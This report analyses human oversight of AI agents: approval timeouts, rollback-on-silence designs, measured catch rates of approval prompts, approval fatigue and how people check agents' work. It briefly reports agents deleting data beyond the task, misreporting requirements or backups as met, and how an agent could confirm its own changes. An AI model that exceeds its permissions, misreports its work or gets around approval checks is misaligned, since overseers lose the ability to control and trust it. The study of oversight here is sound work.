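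| HiveMQ, example for controlled actions | 10 minutes | The agent cancels the action |

If nobody answers an approval request and the customer has not chosen another setting, HiveMQ's default lets the agent act as if a person had approved. HiveMQ says controlled actions never run without explicit approval, but it also tells customers to set "reject" for them. A factory should therefore leave a test request unanswered and check whether the action runs, instead of relying on the word "controlled".

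HiveMQ notes that requests can expire overnight before anyone sees them, and suggests notifying someone on call or running the agent only during staffed hours. It also suggests a short timeout after which the agent goes ahead, but only for actions that are acceptable without approval. If a factory uses that last option for other actions, the agent can take them without approval when nobody is there to notice a mistake.

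Waiting for approval avoids a hasty decision, but AWS lists approval without a timeout as a common mistake because an agent can stall indefinitely when its reviewers are away. Cloudflare's software can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running, though a wait that long suits an expense claim better than a failing server.

A long wait can also mean that an approved action relies on outdated information. In one of Cloudflare's designs, an agent writes a short program, and the software pauses it at the call that needs approval. When the approval arrives, the software reruns the program from the beginning, using saved results for the calls already completed. If the agent checked a server on Friday and someone approves the next step on Monday, the action still relies on Friday's check.

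Escalation passes the request to another person, who also needs time to notice and understand it. A reminder after four hours is useless if the harm becomes permanent after one hour. The second person may not answer either, so the software still needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers.

Developers can also decide by accident what happens when nobody answers. Cloudflare's full timeout example checks whether an approval arrived and ends the task if none did. Its simplest example has the same seven-day timeout but no such check. If an expired wait returns an empty answer, as the full example implies, code copied from the simplest example would pay the expense after a week without an answer.

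### When doing nothing also does harm

Blocking an action when nobody answers is usually the cautious choice for an expense claim, but less clearly so for an emergency stop. In HiveMQ's example of a controlled action, an agent finds that a measurement has failed its quality checks and asks permission to make an emergency stop of the production line. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the agent cancels the request and the line keeps running.

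If the line is putting crooked labels on bottles, asking a person before stopping it means losing some bottles, but that may be worth it because an unnecessary stop is expensive. If a machine is overheating, ten minutes may be enough to destroy it or injure someone. The action is called "stop the line" in both cases, so a single rule for it will be wrong in one of them. A machine that can become dangerous within minutes needs a safety system that stops it without asking anyone, as British nuclear regulators expect for fast faults.

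The disk run presents the same problem. Suppose the agent asks at six on a Friday evening to delete the archive. The disk has 85 GB free, and the database grows by 5 GB an hour. If silence counts as refusal and the agent finds no other space, the disk fills up at eleven on Saturday morning and the database stops. If silence counts as approval, the company may lose the records it needs to rebuild its database.

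The choice depends on the expected cost of each option. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the archive is important, and that losing it would then cost $200,000. The expected cost of going ahead is $10,000. Refusing is cheaper if a stopped database costs $5,000 over the weekend, but not if it costs $20,000, perhaps because of a big sale. However, the company has to choose the setting in advance and probably doesn't know either cost well.

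Power grids leave less time. When a line short-circuits, automatic relays disconnect it within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to answer a prompt. An overloaded line may leave a few minutes, in which an agent might ask to relieve it by cutting off power to part of a town. If nobody answers and the agent does nothing, the line may fail and overload its neighbours, which can cause a wider blackout. But if the agent is allowed to go ahead without an answer, thousands of people may lose power because of a faulty sensor.

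Sometimes the agent can take a temporary measure that delays the problem. On a cloud server, it could enlarge the disk by 300 GB, which would postpone the problem until late on Monday evening without deleting anything. The company would pay for storage it might not need, but that is worth it to let someone look at the archive on Monday morning. When nobody answers, a temporary measure is often better than carrying out the original request or dropping it. But someone has to find the measure and authorise it beforehand, and for the overloaded power line, no such measure may exist.

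### A timeout that restores the old settings

Network engineers have long used a timeout that lets a change go ahead but still provides protection if nobody answers. They usually configure a router, which directs traffic between networks, remotely over the network it serves. A mistake in the new settings can cut off the engineer's own connection, and someone may then have to travel to the router to fix it.

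Juniper's *Commit the Configuration* describes the company's solution, a command called "commit confirmed". The router checks the new settings for syntax errors and applies them at once for a trial period, ten minutes by default. The engineer can make the change permanent with a second command. If the engineer doesn't do so before the trial period ends, the router goes back to the previous settings and notifies everyone who is logged in.

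NETCONF, a standard that lets programs configure network devices, includes a similar command. The standard, as reproduced in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013), also requires the device to restore the old settings if it restarts during the trial or, normally, if the connection used to make the change ends.

This timeout works because the router returns to settings that worked before if nobody confirms the change. An engineer who is locked out by the change can't confirm it, so the router undoes it. The change must also be reversible, and Juniper's routers keep up to 49 earlier sets of settings that they can restore.

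"Commit confirmed" also lets the engineer check that the network works before making the change permanent, whereas a person at an ordinary approval prompt has to predict what a command will do.

Forgetting to confirm a change is annoying but easy to fix. In *junos config commit question*, a discussion on a mailing list for network operators, one engineer describes setting a five-minute trial and an egg timer for three minutes. Without the egg timer, the engineer forgets to confirm, and the router undoes a good change. DeLong (2022) replied that one more command restores the change, because the router also saves it.

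The same design protects less well when restoring the old settings can't undo what the agent did. Restoring a router's settings doesn't bring back the customers' calls it dropped for ten minutes, and removing a bad firewall rule doesn't remove an intruder who has already got in. Ten minutes may also be too short to reveal a fault that appears only under Monday morning's traffic, and the timer gives no protection once someone confirms the change.

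The old state must also be safe to return to. In the disk run, the agent could move the archive to another disk, then move it back unless the engineer confirmed the change. That would protect the files but put 90 GB back on a disk that is filling up. Undoing a change that relieved an overloaded power line has the same problem, because it would bring back the overload.

Finally, the confirmation has to come from a person. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes the same procedure for programs, so an agent could make a change and confirm it a second later. The router would still recover if the agent lost its connection, but no person would have checked the change.

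NETCONF allows someone to confirm a change from a different connection, using an identifier that came with the original change. An agent could make the change and leave an engineer to confirm it. But the agent would have the identifier too, so the company would have to prevent the agent's account from confirming its own changes.

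## Approval prompts: how often people block a dangerous action

Even when a prompt reaches a person in time, it protects the system only if that person blocks the harmful action. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful actions that reviewers block. It is hard to measure in ordinary work because most prompts concern harmless commands and nobody records the harmful ones that people approve. Researchers can measure it by planting a harmful action among the prompts and recording who blocks it.

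### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a large test of this kind. It explains why the company's coding agent would no longer, by default, ask people to approve each action. A classifier that automatically judges each tool call would handle most approvals instead.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed.

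The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier judged the same commands and blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the tester and the classifier both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
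|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6 per cent of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16. They caught only six, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous. A company that assumes the two make unrelated mistakes would therefore overestimate its protection.

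Layer of protection analysis assumes that an operator's response to an alarm fails at least one time in ten, but the testers failed more than eight times in ten. At that rate, approval prompts would prevent only about one in seven of the accidents that would otherwise happen.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show it. If testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline reflects which testers got that far.

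Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains few of the failures. If every tester had blocked commands at the early rate of 17 per cent, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have gone through. Breaks and shorter sessions might have prevented some of the decline, but testers missed five commands in six even near the start.

### Why the real figure could be different

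Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial reason to show that its classifier can replace manual approval. The announcement also omits the number of different commands tested. If there were only ten, the classifier's 89 per cent would be based on little more than ten separate judgements, however many testers took part.

The test also measured only how reviewers handled the planted commands, which were all dangerous, so a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in these sessions.

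The testers had no systems of their own at stake. An engineer who would lose a production database has more reason to read the prompt and is more likely to recognise the database's name. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The experiment is strong evidence that people can miss most dangerous commands while working on something else, but 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how many an engineer would block when looking after a familiar system.

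A smaller experiment produced a much higher catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to allow or deny every action blocked about 60 per cent of the overreaching ones.

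Nothing real was at stake in Yan's study either, so an artificial setting alone doesn't explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. Yan's participants had no other work to do during the simulated day and should have refused more than a third of the requests. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and saw a single dangerous command in a series of ordinary ones. Engineers who use agents usually work in conditions closer to those of Anthropic's testers.

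Some of the approvals in Yan's study are also easy to defend. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. Excluding that call raises the catch rate to 68 per cent. But 12 people let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, though nobody had asked it to. People spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

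Fewer prompts did not lead to more refusals. For a second group, a model had already allowed eight routine actions, so people judged only ten. They approved 46 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. A third group wrote general rules beforehand and chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked these people about actions that went beyond the task, they approved two thirds, so wanting to be asked is a poor sign that someone will refuse.

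Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It had a model grade the harm, and counted harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Such harm occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier.

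This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but users weren't assigned to a mode at random. Those who approved actions by hand may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of which cause serious harm. If the systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, including all ten harmful sessions in each mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3 per cent for manual and 2.4 per cent for automatic, even though the two modes are equally harmful.

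### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 approval prompts, five of them for dangerous commands. A careful engineer refuses those five and another 25 that are harmless but unhelpful. A careless engineer refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97 per cent, but the careful engineer catches every dangerous command, while the careless one catches about one in 33. To tell them apart, someone has to know which commands were dangerous, as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment.

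Anthropic supports its reading by comparison with Claude Code's plans, which users reject 39 per cent of the time when asked to approve them. Users therefore respond very differently depending on what they are asked to approve, which suggests that many do read plans. A plan also covers many actions at once, and users see it before the agent starts work, so changing it takes little effort.

People often reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they intervene. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent). Only 34 per cent named a risky or destructive command. A developer who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong software library has read it closely but might still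 have missed a step that deletes data.

The 97 per cent figure also covers only actions that produce a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent had rules that allow any command, and another 43 per cent had rules that allow anything run through a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule offers little more protection than the first, because an agent can write a short Python program that deletes files or calls a cloud provider.

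Many people also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched to a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode without checks. So a company that requires approval for risky actions may still have engineers whose settings hide most of the prompts.

### Who reads the prompts closely

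The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported similar habits. The researchers listed seven types of action, including running destructive commands, reading secrets and changing production settings. Of the 203 developers, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of these types without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61 per cent, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

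People who review code carefully may therefore still not read prompts carefully. This matters for infrastructure because a command can delete a server without changing any of the code that the developer later reviews.

Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often. Wu and colleagues found no sign that these developers compensated with other safeguards, such as restricted access. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than the others to approve actions without close review for six of the seven types of action.

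Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The better-informed developers may be more honest about their habits, so the difference doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it gives companies little reason to expect that briefing staff on past incidents will make them read prompts.

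The percentages are self-reported, and the researchers recruited volunteers through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the results may not hold for developers in general. "Without close review" could also mean either a quick but sufficient look at a familiar command or no look at all.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Participants said their decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. How closely they checked also varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the work. Quickly approving the same command can therefore be sensible in a test environment but reckless in production.

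For this reason, Salerno and colleagues advise makers of agents not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" button turns an approval into a standing preference. If an engineer clicks it late on a Friday to finish a job, the agent will still act without asking on Monday, perhaps on a different system.

### Prompts that give people nothing to judge

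Even an attentive person can't judge an action if the prompt doesn't show what it will do. In the disk run, the prompt didn't show that the backup software was still using the files.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Some described damage that had already happened, and others described security weaknesses. The researchers found that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt had not given enough information, with some reports in both groups.

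In one example from the study, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, received a request to replace the word "hello" in a single file. It asked for permission to run a dense line of script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who accepted that offer to get past an unreadable prompt would also have let the agent use the command on other files without asking.

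A short prompt can be just as hard to judge. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code setup.py contains. To know what they are approving, a person has to open that file, and perhaps other files it uses.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. This is plausible, but their collection of public reports can't show how often it happens, because people seldom write a report when a prompt works and they refuse a bad command. The reports do show that approval can fail because nobody was asked or because someone was given a bad prompt, and the first was much more common in this collection.

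Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to infrastructure and databases without close review. These developers may just be more careful. However, developers who said they generally reviewed code carefully showed no such difference, so having something concrete to inspect may matter too.

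Some infrastructure tools can produce a similar preview, listing the servers and databases that a change would create, alter or destroy. If an engineer expects to rename a server and the preview lists a database for deletion, they can refuse the change without working out what the command does. A preview would not have helped as much in the disk run, because the engineer already knew that the files would disappear.

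### Why asking about everything can be worse

If every prompt uses up some of a person's attention, a prompt about a harmless action can make them more likely to miss a dangerous one later. Turan (2026) explores this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using a computer simulation with no human participants.

The simulation uses 125 actions that an agent might propose. Turan deliberately weighted the set towards difficult cases and labelled each action by hand. The 83 actions labelled dangerous include any that a person should approve first. A program gives each action a risk score. Actions that reach a chosen threshold go to a reviewer, and the rest run immediately.

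The reviewer never makes a mistake during the first *C* reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20 per cent:

*r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))*

*r* is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, and the load is the number of reviews so far. If C is 25, r is 1 at a load of 25 and 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 at a load of 50. At a load of 65, r falls to 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 however many more prompts arrive.

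Turan then tried different thresholds to find the share of actions that should go to the reviewer:

| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A simplified calculation helps explain the result for C = 25. Sending 64 per cent of the 125 actions for review means 80 reviews. The reviewer's reliability averages about 65 per cent over those 80, but would average about 48 per cent over all 125 because it is at its minimum for the last 60.

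Suppose that eight of the 83 dangerous actions have low risk scores and run without review when the reviewer sees only 80. The reviewer then catches about 65 per cent of the other 75, which is 48. When the reviewer sees everything, including those eight, they catch only 48 per cent of the 83, which is 40. Turan's exact figures differ somewhat because they depend on where the dangerous actions come in the queue.

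The direction of the result follows largely from the assumptions. A reviewer who gets worse with every prompt will do better without the least useful ones, provided that the program can identify them. If the risk scores were useless, the actions the program let through would be as dangerous as the ones it sent for review, and withholding prompts would not have this advantage. Turan states that the fatigue curve is an assumption and that finding the true one would require a study of real reviewers.

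The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches more than Anthropic's testers did, who caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session. If the reviewer's catch rate started there, fell steadily to 5 per cent over the first 50 prompts and then stayed at 5 per cent, the reviewer in the same example would catch about seven of the 83 dangerous actions with 80 prompts and about six with all 125. Reducing the number of prompts hardly helps a reviewer who would miss nearly all the dangerous actions anyway. The remaining prompts also have to be ones that a person can judge and has time to read.

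Turan's reviewer never recovers between prompts, so 65 prompts spread over a month have the same effect as 65 in an hour. Real people rest between shifts, which means a company also needs to consider how quickly the prompts arrive.

### Alarm limits in control rooms

Operators in refineries, chemical plants and power stations have long had a similar problem with alarms. The best-known guidance is Publication 191, *Alarm Systems*, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), whose fourth edition came out in 2024. Britain's safety regulator endorsed the third edition as sensible and proportionate, according to EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*. The International Society of Automation publishes a related standard, ISA-18.2.

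IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles recommended alarm rates. In steady operation, the target is about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator console. About two in that time is suboptimal, and more than two is poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a "flood", which lasts until the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

The target allows ten minutes per alarm because the operator has to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant respond before turning to the next one. *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, by Hollifield, a consultant on the ISA standard's committee, converts the rates into daily totals of about 150 alarms, which is likely to be acceptable, and about 300, which is the most an operator can manage. Hollifield adds that the time needed varies greatly. An operator can restart several stopped pumps in ten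 minutes. But if a tank with three inlets and three outlets is too full, finding the cause may take so long that the operator can handle only a few such alarms in an hour.

Coding agents can exceed these rates. Anthropic says developers using its permission prompts face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A hundred prompts in an eight-hour day come to slightly more than two every ten minutes, just above the control-room maximum. An agent that requests approval for a state-changing action every 20 seconds would send 30 prompts in ten minutes, three times the threshold for a flood.

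The comparison is rough. Many prompts take seconds to answer properly because the action is obviously harmless, such as deleting a cached download. Others take as much work as dealing with the overfull tank, and an engineer who had checked the backup settings before deciding about the archive might have needed all ten minutes. An operator's main job is also to watch the plant, while a developer usually has other work to do and reads prompts in between.

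The published alarm targets are rough estimates of what people can handle. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, calls them a reasonable starting point but says they need more research into what affects operators' performance. It advises plants to survey their own operators and study their own alarm floods.

A low average alarm rate can also hide short floods of alarms. In one of Hollifield's examples, a plant averages 138 alarms a day over a week, comfortably within the target, but 252 of the week's alarms arrive in two floods totaling 70 minutes. Even if the operators could handle one alarm a minute during the floods, they would probably miss 182. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, from an oil and gas industry group, warns that operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute in an emergency quickly abandon the alarm list. One incident at the Longford gas plant in Australia produced 8,500 alarms,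 about 12 a minute.

Approval prompts could bunch up in the same way. During an outage, several engineers may start agents at once to look for the cause and try repairs. The prompts would then arrive when people are busiest and a wrong command could do the most harm, even if the average number of prompts per week is modest.

Control rooms deal with overload mainly by removing alarms. An alarm should indicate a problem that requires the operator to act, so engineers review each one and delete those that don't. According to Hollifield, this usually cuts the number of configured alarms by half to three quarters. Commonly, 10 to 30 alarms produce 60 to 80 per cent of all interruptions. Some of the most frequent alarms come from simple faults, such as a sensor that switches repeatedly between normal and abnormal.

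By this standard, a prompt that people approve almost every time is a candidate for removal. Unlike a control-room alarm that never leads to any action, which is probably useless, a prompt that people approve 999 times may still be worth keeping if the thousandth request would destroy a database. Before removing it, a company should consider the worst thing the action could do and whether a narrower rule could separate the harmless cases from the dangerous ones.

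Suppose a company has 20 agents and each asks for approval six times an hour, for a total of 120 prompts an hour. If each reviewer handles one prompt every ten minutes, the company needs 20 reviewers, one for each agent. Even at the control-room maximum, it needs ten. If it can safely let 95 per cent of the actions run without approval, one reviewer can handle the remaining six prompts an hour.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends setting such a limit explicitly. A company would define how many requests one reviewer can handle in a given period at each level of risk. It would also track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority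 agents or bring in more reviewers. This can delay the agents' work on busy days, but it keeps reviewers from giving each request less attention as more arrive.

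## What people notice when they watch or check an agent's work

A company that removes most approval prompts still needs people to supervise its agents. Someone can watch a run and stop it if it goes wrong, or check the result after the agent finishes. In both cases, a harmful action doesn't wait for a person's review, so the person has to notice it without being prompted.

### From approving actions to watching runs

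People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer actions by hand and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use from late 2025 to early 2026, when the tool still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for experienced users. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

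The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so most turns leave little to watch. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat. An agent that takes a state-changing action every 20 seconds would take about two such actions in a median turn and 135 in a 45-minute one.

Anthropic concludes that people need to be able to step in when it matters, but advises against rules that require approval for every action, because these slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The poor results of approval prompts support this argument. But stepping in helps only within the intervention window, and someone watching the PocketOS agent would have had nine seconds from the delete request. Watching is better suited to harm that builds up over many steps, such as an agent misconfiguring one server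 after another.

### Why an interruption isn't a catch

Anthropic reads the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent actively. Its breakdown of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted by reason, suggests that most had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't show how many.

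Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, found a similar mixture when 20 people completed 400 web tasks with an agent. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to express preferences they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste, and to help the agent with awkward menus. A few stopped it early to avoid a mistake they couldn't undo. Some people hardly ever intervened, while others took control late in the task and kept it.

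More interventions can mean closer attention, harder tasks or a different group of users. A drop can also have different causes. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have had fewer mistakes to correct, or they may have stopped looking for them.

An interruption count, like an approval rate, doesn't show how many harmful actions people missed. Measuring the share they catch therefore requires experiments with planted errors.

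### Checking finished work

Most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks in which people verify an output, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), and research on how people oversee agents at work is only beginning. The experiments are therefore better evidence of where checking fails than of how often it fails on the job.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, it wrote faulty code that failed an automatic test, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it wrote faulty code that passed the test, which the researchers call a silent defect. They had told participants that the test covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct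 code.

Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Few of the failures came from not checking at all:

| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
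| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code directly, and missed or failed to fix the remaining 43. For 23 of these, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. For six, they relied only on the automatic test.

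One task shows why general checks fail. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example ran correctly, and so did a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero.

The disk run has the same problem. An engineer who checks afterwards will find that the database answers queries and the disk has free space. To discover that the archive mattered, the engineer would have to try restoring the database to a moment last Tuesday. That check is unrelated to disk space, so someone would have to think of it separately.

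Participants gave little sign of knowing when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident as when they had fixed the defect, so a company can't find its weak reviews by asking people how sure they are.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were slightly more informative, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they succeeded. Successful tasks also took nearly twice as long, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, but some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that a slower review would have found more. People who succeeded spent a larger share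 of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so counting clicks and keystrokes would be a poor way to measure their attention.

Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although only six participants were beginners and only seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

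The improvement in the second round is encouraging. Participants checked about as often as before but targeted their checks better. However, they had just learned which of their solutions were faulty, and one said this made them suspect a trap. Such quick feedback is unusual. An engineer whose agent has deleted an archive, for example, may not learn about the mistake for months.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came straight after a task in which the test had failed, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when they had completed one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with 8 to 75 per cent of defects fixed. It is plausible that one success is enough to restore people's trust, but the result doesn't establish how quickly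 their caution fades.

### When a better display raises confidence

If people check the wrong things, a display that directs them to the right ones should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft Research in three studies of 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a tool whose agent operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

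In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. Another participant believed the agent's record of putting three items in a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser held two.

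In the second study, the researchers tested three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so part of the gap may reflect their difficulty. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart mostly shows the agent's plan, which can look sensible even when one of its steps contains a mistake.

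The third study compared the original display with a new one that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent, or two more correct judgments out of 48.

Even that gain came only from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers. The reported averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, raising their average rating from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

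The ticks beside each requirement may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared the new display by hand but based it on the agent's account, so it showed a green tick beside a requirement that the agent had wrongly reported as met. A deployment tool that builds its checklist from an agent's report has the same weakness. Such a tool should tick "Backups verified" only if a program other than the agent has tested a backup.

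A study of 12 people is too small to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays. Few people would do that at work, since the agent is meant to save them the effort.

### Watching an agent while it works

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output and need to assess its actions during the run. Assessing actions as they happen gives people a chance to prevent harm, provided they notice more while watching than they would afterwards.

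*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people who watched an agent use manipulative web pages. Each of the 16 pages contained one "dark pattern", a design that steers people into a choice against their interests, such as a box already ticked to share their data. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. They supervised it by watching recordings, which they could pause, and skipped ahead to show that they disagreed with an action.

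On ten of the pages, supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone did, and on two they avoided it less often. On the other four, both groups always avoided it. The pre-ticked box succeeded against two thirds of the people working alone but only a fifth of the supervised runs.

Much of this may have been the agent's doing. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator on the same pages without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five pages depended most on human judgment, and there the results were mixed:

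| Manipulation | Avoided by people alone | Avoided in supervised runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Information hidden on the page | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Participants usually examined an action closely when the agent asked for confirmation or did something unexpected, and otherwise accepted its choices. They often ended a task because the agent had behaved oddly, for example by not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This sometimes protected them from a manipulation they hadn't spotted. Stopping at every oddity disrupts real work more than it did this experiment, where nobody needed the purchase.

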